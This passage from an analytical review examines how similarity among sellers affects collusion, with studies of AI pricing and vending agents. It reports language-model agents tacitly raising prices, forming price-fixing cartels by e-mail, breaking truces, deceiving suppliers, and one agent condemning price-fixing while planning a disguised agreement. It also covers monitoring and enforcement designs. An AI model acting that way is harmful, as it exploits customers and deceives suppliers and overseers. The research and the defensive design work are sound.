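An Illinois jury reached the opposite conclusion in the food manufacturers' case. It found that producers had limited the number of hens by means including cage space and early slaughter, and had exported eggs to reduce domestic supply (Fortune, 2023). The $17.7 million award was trebled to a $53.3 million judgment, according to Law360's *Kraft Foods Global, Inc. et al v. United Egg Producers, Inc*. Cal-Maine, one of the losing producers, said the changes responded to demands from consumers and retailers for better treatment of hens, according to Food Processing's *Jury Awards $17.8 Million to Kraft, Kellogg, General Mills and Nestle*.

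The producers could have cared about hens and still benefited from higher prices. Sellers' agents might likewise publish a shared commitment to accept only a few jobs at a time, which could both improve the work and raise its price. Sellers can also collude without such a commitment. *Egg Price Fixing Case Leads to Multistate Settlement Deal* (Jackson, 2026) describes separate allegations that executives at Cal-Maine and two other producers communicated to align their bidding between 2022 and 2025. Cal-Maine denied wrongdoing.

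### Social ties among cartel members

Economic models usually treat each firm as a single decision-maker, but the people who run a cartel must trust each other not to cheat or go to the authorities. Jaspers contrasts the economic approach to cartels, which starts from the incentive to cheat, with a social approach, which focuses on how members come to trust each other.

*On the sociology of cartels* (Haucap and Heldman, 2023) covers 15 German cartels and the 158 people prosecuted for taking part. Only two were women. There would have been about 17 if the share of women had matched that in top management in construction, which at 11 percent was the lowest of any German industry. Of the 106 people whose experience was known, 90 had worked in their industry or firm for more than ten years. Members of nine cartels met around trade association events, and six cartels gave themselves names.

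Court records describe how some of these ties developed. Beer executives who met at trade fairs and conferences complained about market conditions and eventually coordinated their prices. Sales managers in the sweets cartel felt that powerful retailers were extorting them, and came to see themselves as a "community of destiny". Some of the sweets makers had previously shared information in a legal cartel, which made it easier to move on to subjects they couldn't legally discuss.

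This is better evidence that familiarity and status matter than that shared values do. Senior executives tend to be older and experienced whether or not they collude, and Haucap and Heldman had no comparison group of executives who had stayed out of cartels. The authorities had also caught all 15 cartels in the study, and undetected cartels may have different members. The shortage of women may have little to do with a preference for similar partners. In a related laboratory experiment, women were less likely than men to cooperate when doing so harmed an outsider. Willingness to harm customers may therefore matter more than similarity.

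### Why similarity may not help sellers

Sellers that sincerely put fairness to customers first should refuse to collude, so a filter that selected them would protect buyers. Selecting sellers for solidarity among producers could harm buyers, as could selecting for "principal benefit", since higher prices benefit the sellers' principals. A check that measures only whether two agents share a value would not distinguish among these values, and a seller that intended to collude could declare fairness to customers without giving anything up.

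Similar sellers may also compete harder because they appeal to the same buyers. Sellers with different values may each have loyal customers, which makes undercutting less tempting but also makes a price war less damaging. In the earlier example, where two sellers have 20 captive buyers each and share a market of another 60, each seller earns $2,000 on average when they compete. It would earn $5,000 by colluding at $100 and $8,000 by undercutting. The required δ is (8,000 − 5,000) / (8,000 − 2,000) = 0.5, the same as without captive buyers. Ivaldi and colleagues consider the effect of such differences ambiguous in general.

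Unequal sellers can collude if they divide the market unequally. The seller with costs of $40 needs a δ of 0.75 if it serves half of the 100 buyers, but both sellers need only 0.6 if it serves 60. A large seller can also lead a cartel by cutting its output when demand is weak and punishing members that sell too much. Levenstein and Suslow cite studies of Saudi Arabia's role in the oil cartel OPEC as an example, but note that smaller members may struggle to discipline a leader.

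Actual cartels often differ from the small groups of similar firms that, in theory, should collude most easily. Davies and Olczak argue in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* that the standard model fits tacit collusion more easily than explicit cartels. The prosecuted cartels they examined had six members on average, often of very different sizes. In a laboratory market that Fonseca and Normann (2014) studied in *Endogenous Cartel Formation*, groups of four sellers formed cartels more often than pairs did. Pairs seem to have needed cartels less because their prices stayed high for longer after a cartel broke up. Small groups of similar sellers may therefore be rare in court records partly because they can keep prices high without a prosecutable agreement.

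### Trust between partners and trust between rivals

Two trading partners both gain when they trust each other to protect data or deliver on time. The two sellers in the first example also gain when they trust each other to keep the price at $100, but their entire gain comes from their customers, who are outside the relationship. The sellers earn $4,000 a day between them, and their customers pay $4,000 more than they would under competition. If the higher price also drove some buyers away, the buyers would lose more than the sellers gained.

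Groups can use the same methods to sustain both kinds of trust. According to Greif, the Maghribi merchants shared news of embezzlement and excluded the embezzlers. A cartel could do the same to members who offer discounts. Expulsion protects customers when the offence is leaking their data, but it may help the group exploit them when the offence is "undermining fair prices".

Sellers can also be both partners and rivals. Two courier companies' agents might hand parcels to each other on some routes and compete for customers on others. Their record of reliable deliveries would make them better partners, but it would also give each more reason to expect the other to hold its price. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that cooperation between competitors can give them more ways to retaliate. If one courier cut its prices, the other could punish it by delaying its parcels.

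## What experiments show about similarity and collusion among AI agents

Pricing software can keep prices high even when nobody designed it to collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple programs compete in a simulated market using *Q-learning*, in which each program tries different prices, keeps a running estimate of what each one earns, and gradually settles on the best. Identical programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without exchanging messages, and they still did so when their costs or demand differed. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that language models also collude and may start doing so sooner. The wording of the models' instructions affected how high prices rose, but they stayed above the competitive level.

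In a 2024 study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Sellers may need to work alike to collude, but the result doesn't establish this, because stations that have all adopted algorithms may still use different ones, and a single station without an algorithm could have held prices down by undercutting the others.

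In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced differences between sellers one at a time to test whether collusion would survive.

### Sellers that differ in patience, data or size

In the basic experiment, two copies of an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, sold similar products that cost $1 to supply. Each agent set a price every round. It could see its own past prices, sales and profits and its rival's past prices, but not the demand formula. The agents couldn't send messages. A lower price attracted more buyers, but not all of them. In this market the competitive price is about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge $1.92.

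Keppo and colleagues set each agent's patience by stating a discount factor in its prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
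| Two myopic | $1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model (14B) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient language model and trained Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Never |
| The same, with the program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Never |

A myopic seller ignores future profits, so in theory a patient seller can't collude with it. Yet the mixed pair's prices stayed 10 percent above the competitive level. In a typical run, the patient seller settled at about $1.65 and the myopic one at $1.60. Under the demand formula, the myopic seller would have earned the most against the patient seller's price by charging about $1.55, so some of the markup came from its failure to choose its most profitable price.

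The result for unequal data fits the theory better. Let m be the probability that a seller's rival notices a price cut. With the profits πC, πD and πN from the earlier condition for collusion, the seller needs

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / ((πD − πC) + m(πC − πN)).

For two sellers that earn $2,000 each by colluding and $4,000 by undercutting, the threshold is 0.5 if the rival always notices, 0.67 if it notices half the time and 0.8 if it notices a quarter of the time. The seller with better data therefore has more incentive to undercut, because its rival is less likely to notice. In a typical run, the uninformed seller stayed at $1.60 and ignored the informed seller's attempt to lead prices up to $1.65. The informed seller then tried undercutting and settled at $1.55.

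A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model held its price fairly steady from early on, while the smaller one experimented for hundreds of rounds before following it. But the two models belonged to the same family, so this result is weak evidence about sellers whose models come from different developers.

Prices never settled when Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, and they conclude that such a pairing prevents coordination entirely. The price levels support that conclusion less clearly. For those runs, the table shows the lower of the two final prices, and against a program that was still learning, that price was 8 percent above the competitive level. Buyers did no better than when they faced two language models with unequal data.

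### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues report markups of 36 percent with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. They calculate all three from a competitive price of $1.47, which is correct only for two sellers. Under their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, so the true markups are larger.

| Patient sellers | Price | Reported markup | Competitive price for this number | Markup over that price |
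|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices never settled in the five-seller market. The $1.51 figure is the average of the lowest final price in each run, so the typical seller charged more. Collusion clearly weakened with more than three sellers, but it probably didn't disappear.

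Three sellers did better than two. Their price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge under the formula, but it is also a round number that three agents could easily have chosen independently. These results suggest that the price could rise by as much as a third if a buyer's hard filter cut the number of eligible sellers from five to three.

### A second model

Keppo and colleagues repeated the main conditions with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57 percent above the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced the markup to 36 percent, and unequal data reduced it to 42 percent. These differences between sellers removed a smaller share of the markup than they did with DeepSeek.

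It's hard to call $2.31 successful collusion. It is well above the monopoly price, and two sellers charging it would lose so many buyers that they would earn only about 7 percent more than under competition. At $2.00, the average for agents with unequal patience, they would earn about 50 percent more. The difference in patience lowered the price but may have helped the sellers. Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.05, barely more than their costs and far less than was in their own interest. Because agents missed the profitable price in both directions, these results don't reliably show how much a given difference would matter in a real market.

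### Patience and openness as values

The difference in patience is the closest to a difference in values, because each agent's prompt specified what to care about. A principal might declare something similar, such as "long-term relationships" or "quick sales".

Two patient sellers charge more than a mixed pair, but matching by patience also puts myopic sellers together, and they compete. Suppose a market has equal numbers of patient and myopic sellers, and each buyer faces two of them. With DeepSeek, the average price is $1.62 if every pair is mixed. If the sellers are perfectly sorted, the patient pairs charge $1.80 and the myopic pairs charge $1.47, for an average of $1.64. With GPT-5-mini, sorting would reduce the average from $2.00 to $1.68.

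Sorting by patience would thus mostly change which buyers pay more. A filter that removed the myopic sellers from the market would do more harm, and buyers might create one without realising it by insisting on "long-term relationships".

Openness as a declared value corresponds to data access in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. Suppose an openness-first seller publishes its prices and a privacy-first seller hides its prices from rivals. When the two compete, only the privacy-first seller can see its rival's prices, as in the condition that produced a 7 percent markup. Two openness-first sellers can see each other's prices, as in the pair that reached 22 percent. Keppo and colleagues did not test two uninformed sellers, which is what a privacy-first pair would be. In theory, both would find it easier to cheat on a collusive price, so matching sellers by declared values could raise prices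 for customers of openness-first sellers and leave customers of privacy-first sellers no worse off.

Model size and type of algorithm are more like status than values. Sellers with similar values could differ in both.

The experiment gave agents no information about whether their rivals resembled them. The two myopic DeepSeek sellers were copies of one model, yet they competed their prices down to $1.47. Matching by declared values would add that information, which could give even myopic agents a reason to cooperate.

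### Reasoning from similarity

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, choosing at the same time. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

If the agents always reach the same decision, they either both cooperate and earn 2 points each or both defect and earn 1 point each. An agent that works this out might conclude that it should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*. It is controversial, because whether it is sound depends on the decision theory used. Under *evidential decision theory* the agent should cooperate, since its own choice is evidence of what the other will choose. Under *causal decision theory* it should defect, since neither choice causes the other and defecting earns one more point whatever the other agent does.

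Sellers that reason this way could collude even if they did not care about future profits. Ordinary tacit collusion relies on the threat of a later price war, but a superrational seller could keep its price high on its last day in business if it believed its rival was reasoning the same way.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models think like this. They gave nine models the game above and told each one that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. In the prompt, they defined this as how similarly the two reasoned about the same strategic problem, and said that each agent was trying to maximise its own points and that the other had the same information. Each model made ten decisions at each level.

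When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, the models diverged:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.
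- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but not at all at the highest scores.
- GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every level and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the split. GPT-5.4 mini treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker and defected even at a similarity score of 100 percent, reasoning that two similar agents would both see that defecting was better. Others took the score as the probability that the other agent would copy their choice. Almost all of them tried to maximise their own points, and few mentioned the total for both players. An agent with that motive has as much reason to cooperate with a rival seller as with a trading partner.

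More capable models may be more inclined to reason from similarity. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

### When cooperation becomes stable

Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium that describes this behaviour. Two agents follow the same strategy, and each assumes that if it switched, the other would make the same switch with probability b, the *similarity value*, and would otherwise keep its current strategy. The strategy is a *similarity equilibrium* if, on that assumption, neither agent expects to gain from any switch.

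If both agents cooperate, each gets 2. An agent that considers defecting expects 3 points if the other keeps cooperating and 1 if it defects too, which comes to

3(1 − b) + 1b = 3 − 2b.

This is at most 2 when b is at least 0.5. If both agents defect, each gets 1, but an agent that considers cooperating expects 2b, which is more than 1 when b is above 0.5. Mutual cooperation is then the only similarity equilibrium. When b is 0, the definition becomes the standard *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. When b is 1, the agents must choose whatever shared strategy is best for both.

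In the helping game, where a helper loses c and the partner gains g, cooperation is stable by the same steps when b · g > c. This is Bergstrom's condition with the similarity value b in place of the assortment index. Unlike the assortment index, which depends on whom cooperators actually meet, b can be wrong. Agents can therefore start cooperating because of a false score, and an agent that trusts one may end up worse off.

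The models followed the theory fairly well when the payoffs changed. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 0.5, and the models' choices did not really change. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5 and the reward for exploiting a cooperator from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.2. A larger increase lowers it to 0.1. In these two versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time once scores reached 10 to 30 percent.

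Cooperation was much harder to achieve in groups of three. In one game, each player could contribute a point to a common pool, which grew by half before the three players divided it equally. The theoretical threshold is again 0.5, but only Gemini cooperated at high rates from a score of 60 percent. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, three sellers set higher prices than two did. Those sellers had hundreds of rounds to find a common price, while players in the pool game made only one decision.

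### The closest game to pricing

The closest Kundu and colleagues came to a pricing experiment was the *Traveler's Dilemma*, which they describe as two sellers that each name a price of $2, $3, $4 or $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. The agents played once, for points, and no customers paid more when they cooperated.

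Two sellers that both charge $5 earn $5 each. If one drops to $4, it earns $6 if the other stays at $5 and $4 if the other drops too. Its average earnings are 6 − 2b, where b is the probability that the other seller makes the same change. The $5 price is therefore stable when b is at least 0.5, and it is the only stable price when b is above two thirds. When both sellers charge the lowest price, $2, a seller that raises its price to $5 expects to earn 5b, compared with $2 if it stays. That price can therefore also persist when b is no more than 0.4.

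Gemini and DeepSeek behaved much as they had in the first game, except that DeepSeek mostly avoided the top price when the similarity score was 100 percent. Gemma chose the top price only when the score was 100 percent, and then about 60 percent of the time. Claude's choices were scattered. GPT-5.4 mini ignored the score and chose the lowest price in 50 to 70 percent of cases. A similarity score can evidently lead some models not to undercut, but a seller that relied on it would need to know which model its rival used.

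### Scores that carry no information

A compatibility check compares values, whereas the score in the first experiment described reasoning. Kundu and colleagues narrowed this gap by telling agents that the score came from a particular test both had taken. The tests covered moral dilemmas, personality, career interests or expert knowledge. The choice of test had little effect on how often the models cooperated.

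In two control tests, an outside process flipped coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score measured how often the two sequences matched. The prompt explained this and told the model to think hard about how relevant the test was. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

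Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Compatibility scores could similarly lead sellers to cooperate. For example, two sellers with blank cards would get a perfect score under the conflict rule, and some models might treat that as a reason to expect cooperation.

How a check presents its result could also matter. When Kundu and colleagues described the same scores as percentages of difference, Claude always defected, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Gemini hardly changed. A check that listed two sellers' conflicts might therefore encourage less cooperation than one that reported their agreement, even if both used the same cards.

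In another test, five models answered the questions, and the researchers calculated how often each pair agreed. The models then played the game knowing their real scores. An average payoff of 1 would mean they always defected, and 2 that they always cooperated. The average payoff was 1.73 with scores from the moral questions and 1.71 with scores from the personality questions, but only 1.02 with scores from expert-level academic questions.

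The models, which came from four developers, agreed on most of the moral questions but few of the academic ones. A score based on widely shared moral views could therefore be high for almost any two agents, and could lead sellers with little else in common to cooperate. When the models instead judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on the academic test.

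### Price agreements between vending agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as possible over a simulated year. Unlike the agents in the pricing experiments, these agents can e-mail each other, and several have used e-mail to fix prices.

Claude World, a fan site, says Claude Opus 4.6 recruited Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 into a price-fixing agreement. The agreement set prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Futurism also reports the cartel and the $3 price for water. The models came from three developers, so this collusion did not require a shared developer.

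In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. The two Claude models may have colluded because they come from the same developer, or they may be more willing than GPT-5.5 to collude with any model. The runs can't distinguish these explanations because Opus 4.8 never received a proposal from another developer's model.

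Those differences are large. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but a larger share of its e-mails were also about coordination. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had already reported that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models.

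Fable 5's stated views were a poor guide to its conduct. In one run it wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A principal who checked only the first statement would have considered it a safe choice. But Fable 5 knew it was in a simulation with no real customers, and an agent might take its stated objection more seriously in a real market.

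AI agents that readily form cartels may also be quick to break them, so an agreement doesn't guarantee high prices for long. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited until the others had agreed, and cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for the chance to take its rivals' customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one.

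Later models behaved differently again. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the three models did not collude in any of their four Arena games, although all three deceived suppliers. With so few games, and different rivals each time, it isn't clear whether the change came from the models or from their rivals.

Sellers can also avoid competing without any agreement. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* describes simulations in which agents told only to maximise profit came to specialise in different products. They left each other's products alone for hundreds of periods and charged well above competitive prices. Privacy-first and openness-first sellers might divide customers in the same way. Specialisation can also lower costs, so a divided market proves collusion only if prices are higher than those costs justify.

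### How to test declared values

None of these studies gave competing sellers declared values and measured the effect on prices. Keppo and colleagues varied patience, data and models, Kundu and colleagues varied a similarity score in games without customers, and Andon Labs compared whole models. The closest thing to an ethical instruction was a prompt in which Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, which kept patient agents' prices close to cost.

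A direct test could run every seller on the same model, with the same costs, patience and data, and give some pairs matching values and others conflicting ones. Only half of the pairs would see each other's declarations. If matching raised prices only when the declarations were visible, the sellers would be responding to similarity. If it raised prices by the same amount in both groups, the values would be changing how the agents set prices.

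The choice of values would matter too. Pairing sellers that both declare "fast delivery" would test whether any shared value is enough to encourage collusion, while pairing sellers that both declare "fairness to customers" would test whether some values protect buyers. Including myopic sellers would test whether similarity can sustain high prices without the threat of a price war. Time is the main obstacle, since a full 1,000-round run of Keppo and colleagues' experiment took two to three days.

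## Rules and designs that could limit the harms

### Refusing only over relevant conflicts

A market separates less if agents refuse a partner only when a conflict between their values affects the deal. A privacy-first agent might refuse to let an openness-first partner handle medical records but still buy printer paper from it. mnemom's compatibility check already takes a description of the task, so developers could build this rule from existing software.

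Suppose one deal in four in the market of 100 agents involves confidential terms. If agents never cross groups for those deals and choose partners at random for the rest, about 32 percent of all deals are mixed and the assortativity coefficient, r, is 0.25. When agents choose at random for all other deals, r equals the share of deals for which they refuse to cross groups.

If a rule lets agents screen partners only on values relevant to the deal, someone still has to decide which values are relevant. An agent that interprets privacy broadly could treat it as relevant to any order, since even an order for a box of paper includes a delivery address. Some principals also object to the partner rather than the deal. A person who won't give money to a company that sells customer data will object even to a purchase that involves no customer data. The rule therefore makes more sense as a default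 that principals can replace with stricter screening than as a limit on what they may refuse.

### Ranking partners instead of filtering them

A principal could have its agent add a fixed amount to the quotes of poorly matched suppliers when comparing prices, instead of excluding them with a hard filter. In the earlier example, 100 capable suppliers quoted between $100 and $200, and a filter that left three of them raised the average price to $125. If the agent instead adds $10 for a poor fit, it buys from one of the three compatible suppliers about 30 percent of the time. It pays about $102 on average, and never more than $10 above the cheapest quote.

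Ranking also limits how much sellers can charge captive buyers. If those buyers would switch sellers to save $10, a seller can charge them at most $10 more than its nearest rival does.

The principal has to accept an incompatible partner in about 70 percent of these purchases, and some principals will refuse. A ranking can also turn into a filter by accident. If an agent sorts 1,000 suppliers by compatibility and reads only the first 20, all 20 will come from the 31 that agree on all five values, and the agent will never see a cheaper offer from anyone else. To avoid this, the agent has to combine compatibility and price in one score before it cuts the list.

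### Hiding labels, and the right to refuse

Visible labels can trigger favouritism even when they are meaningless, so a platform could hide declarations, brands and model names from agents unless the deal depends on them. *House Rules* describes an experimental economy in which agents played poker, traded code and chatted. When they could see each other's model families, one agent asked another on the same model to coordinate, and got no answer. One unanswered message is weak evidence, but hiding the labels would have prevented it.

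Hiding labels prevents informed refusal, because a principal can't avoid companies that sell customer data without knowing which ones do. One compromise is for the platform to compare the cards itself, apply each principal's refusals, and show the agent only the remaining partners, without their labels. Principals could look up the labels of past partners to check that the platform had followed their wishes. But the platform would then hold everyone's refusals, and sellers would pay well to learn which buyers have no other acceptable seller.

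Rival sellers rarely need to know each other's values, so the conflict hardly arises between them. Some models cooperate more when they receive a high similarity score, so showing sellers how compatible they are with competitors adds a risk of collusion for little benefit.

### Reserving matches for dissimilar partners

A platform could reserve some matches for partners with different values. If agents form opinions by averaging their contacts' views, this helps most in markets that have almost completely split. Suppose a market has an r of 0.96 and the platform starts filling one deal in ten at random. This lowers r only to 0.86, but the gap between the groups shrinks to 1 percent of its original size in 32 rounds instead of 113. In a market with an r of 0.76, the same rule would cut the time only from 17 rounds to 13.

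Reserving matches for random partners mostly burdens openness-first agents, the smaller group, because a random partner is more often incompatible with them than with privacy-first agents. Reserved matches can also be unstable in Gale and Shapley's sense, which gives some agents a reason to leave the platform. Reserving places in search results instead of deals would avoid this, but agents with hard filters would ignore those places.

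Reservations are easiest to run where a platform makes the matches centrally. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared central matching with free negotiation among AI agents and found that central matching generally produced more stable and efficient results. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do under Gale and Shapley's procedure and a more efficient variant of it. These findings are encouraging for central matching in general, but a reservation deliberately overrides some of the preferences that agents report.

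### Reviewers from outside the group

An outside reviewer is useful if it makes different mistakes from the group. Choosing a reviewer with different declared values or from a different model family doesn't guarantee this. A platform could test candidates on work with planted faults and appoint those that catch what the group misses. The reviewer should commit to a verdict before seeing the group's. The group should receive that verdict without the reviewer's declared values, because agents tend to discount correct answers from outsiders. The agent under review shouldn't choose its reviewer, since it could pick a lenient one.

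If 2 percent of contracts still contain a fault after the group's own check, and an outside reviewer catches three quarters of those faults, the reviewer will find about one fault per 67 contracts. At $3 per review, each fault found costs about $200, which is cheap for contracts about medical records but far too expensive for orders of printer paper.

Outside review also conflicts with some of the values that agents declare. A privacy-first principal may not want an openness-first agent to read its contracts. Removing names and prices would help, but the removed parts may contain the fault.

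### Auditing who receives offers

An agent can show favouritism just by choosing who gets discounts, so an auditor needs to know who asked for an offer and who received each one, as well as what the agent did.

Small biases take a lot of data to detect. If an agent offers discounts to 30 percent of compatible buyers and 20 percent of the others, an auditor needs about 290 enquiries from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the difference might arise because the groups ordered different things. Auditors could remove that problem by sending test enquiries that are identical except for the declared value, as studies of hiring do with matched résumés. However, an agent might recognise a test and behave better.

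Audits work against two of the other protections. The auditor needs the labels that the platform hides from agents, and if rivals can read the records of offers, they can sustain collusion more easily. These records should therefore go only to the auditor, at least until they are too old to help sellers police a price agreement.

### Written bans and enforced rules

A platform could also forbid collusion. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written ban is enough in *Institutional AI*. In each run, two AI agents each managed a firm that could make products A and B. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50. The other firm's costs were the reverse in the earlier study that the researchers followed. Every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but they could divide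 the market by each leaving one product to the other.

Some agents received no rules. Others received a notice that prohibited colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. A third group faced a program that tracked public quantities and market shares. It responded to suspicious patterns first with a warning, then with fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally with suspension. Firms could recover their standing by spreading their output across both products. Each condition ran 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs.

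| Average over 90 runs | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Level of collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ban made no reliable difference overall. Grok's average level of collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The notice also included an instruction to set the quantities that would maximise the agent's own firm's profit, which may have weakened the ban. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, an instruction to avoid collusion kept GPT-5-mini agents' prices close to cost. Written bans evidently can work, but a platform can't assume that a ban that worked in one market will work in another.

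Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. It mostly corrected agents rather than deterring them, since 81 of the 90 runs needed at least one intervention, and the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Mixing models didn't reduce collusion. Without rules, the three mixed pairs averaged a collusion level of 3.2 and the three matched pairs 3.0, so requiring rivals to run on different models would probably have achieved little.

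The experiment is less conclusive about prices. The researchers measured collusion by how far firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, and agents knew that the program was monitoring almost the same things. Agents could satisfy both the researchers' measures and the program by spreading their output across markets. Under the demand formula of the study the researchers replicated, dividing the market completely would raise prices from about $63 to $70, but it would also let each firm make only what it makes cheaply, so some of the specialisation that the program punished was efficient. Lower profits don't prove that prices fell either, because they partly reflect the fines.

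Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence. If p is the probability that collusion triggers a penalty, S the expected penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding, enforcement is sufficient when

p · S ≥ Δπ.

Under the same demand formula, dividing the market raises each firm's profit from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round. The smallest fine would take $630 of that $1,800, so it would deter a firm that expected to be caught at least 57 percent of the time. The two sellers in the earlier pricing example are harder to deter because they would make no profit if they competed. Each gains $2,000 a day from colluding, so if a monitor catches them one day in ten, the penalty must be at least $20,000.

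Detection would also be harder in a real agent market, where many prices are private. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest adapting other human measures, including leniency for whistleblowers, but note that collusion is hard to attribute to particular agents. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* lists costly enforcement and cascades of punishment among the ways governed groups of agents can fail.

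Market rules can also change behaviour without penalties. In *House Rules*, agents with the same cooperative instructions made an average of 12.2 purchases in three hours when they could read public reviews, and 2.5 when they couldn't.

### Rewarding sellers that cut prices

A platform can make collusion less attractive by sending more buyers to sellers that cut their prices. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), in theory and in simulations with Q-learning programs. In theory, the rules helped even when sellers were very patient. In the simulations, the platform sometimes had to consider sellers' past prices and favour some sellers over others, so that a price cut kept benefiting the seller after rivals had responded.

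For the two sellers who collude at $100, with a discount factor, δ, of 0.99, undercutting becomes the better choice if the platform guarantees the cheaper seller all the buyers for 69 days. With five sellers, 23 days would be enough, because each has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose. A hard filter that reduces five sellers to two would therefore triple how long the guarantee has to last.

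Giving the top position to the cheapest seller leaves buyers with little variety while that seller has all the prominence. A price cut of a few cents hardly benefits buyers, so the platform would need to require a worthwhile reduction. The reward also has no effect on buyers whose filters exclude the cheapest seller. It conflicts directly with ranking by values, because a platform can't give its top position to both the cheapest seller and the most compatible one.

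### Information exchange and shared pricing software

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Sellers that independently decide to match each other's high prices generally don't break it. Courts usually judge exchanges of information by their likely effects rather than treating them as automatically illegal. Sharing recent, private data about individual prices is riskier than sharing old, aggregated or public data.

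The RealPage case tested how these principles apply when competitors share software instead of talking to each other. RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024 and later added several landlords, including Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) sets out two theories. One is that landlords unlawfully shared confidential data through RealPage. The other is that by adopting software they knew was likely to align their pricing, they agreed with RealPage to align it.

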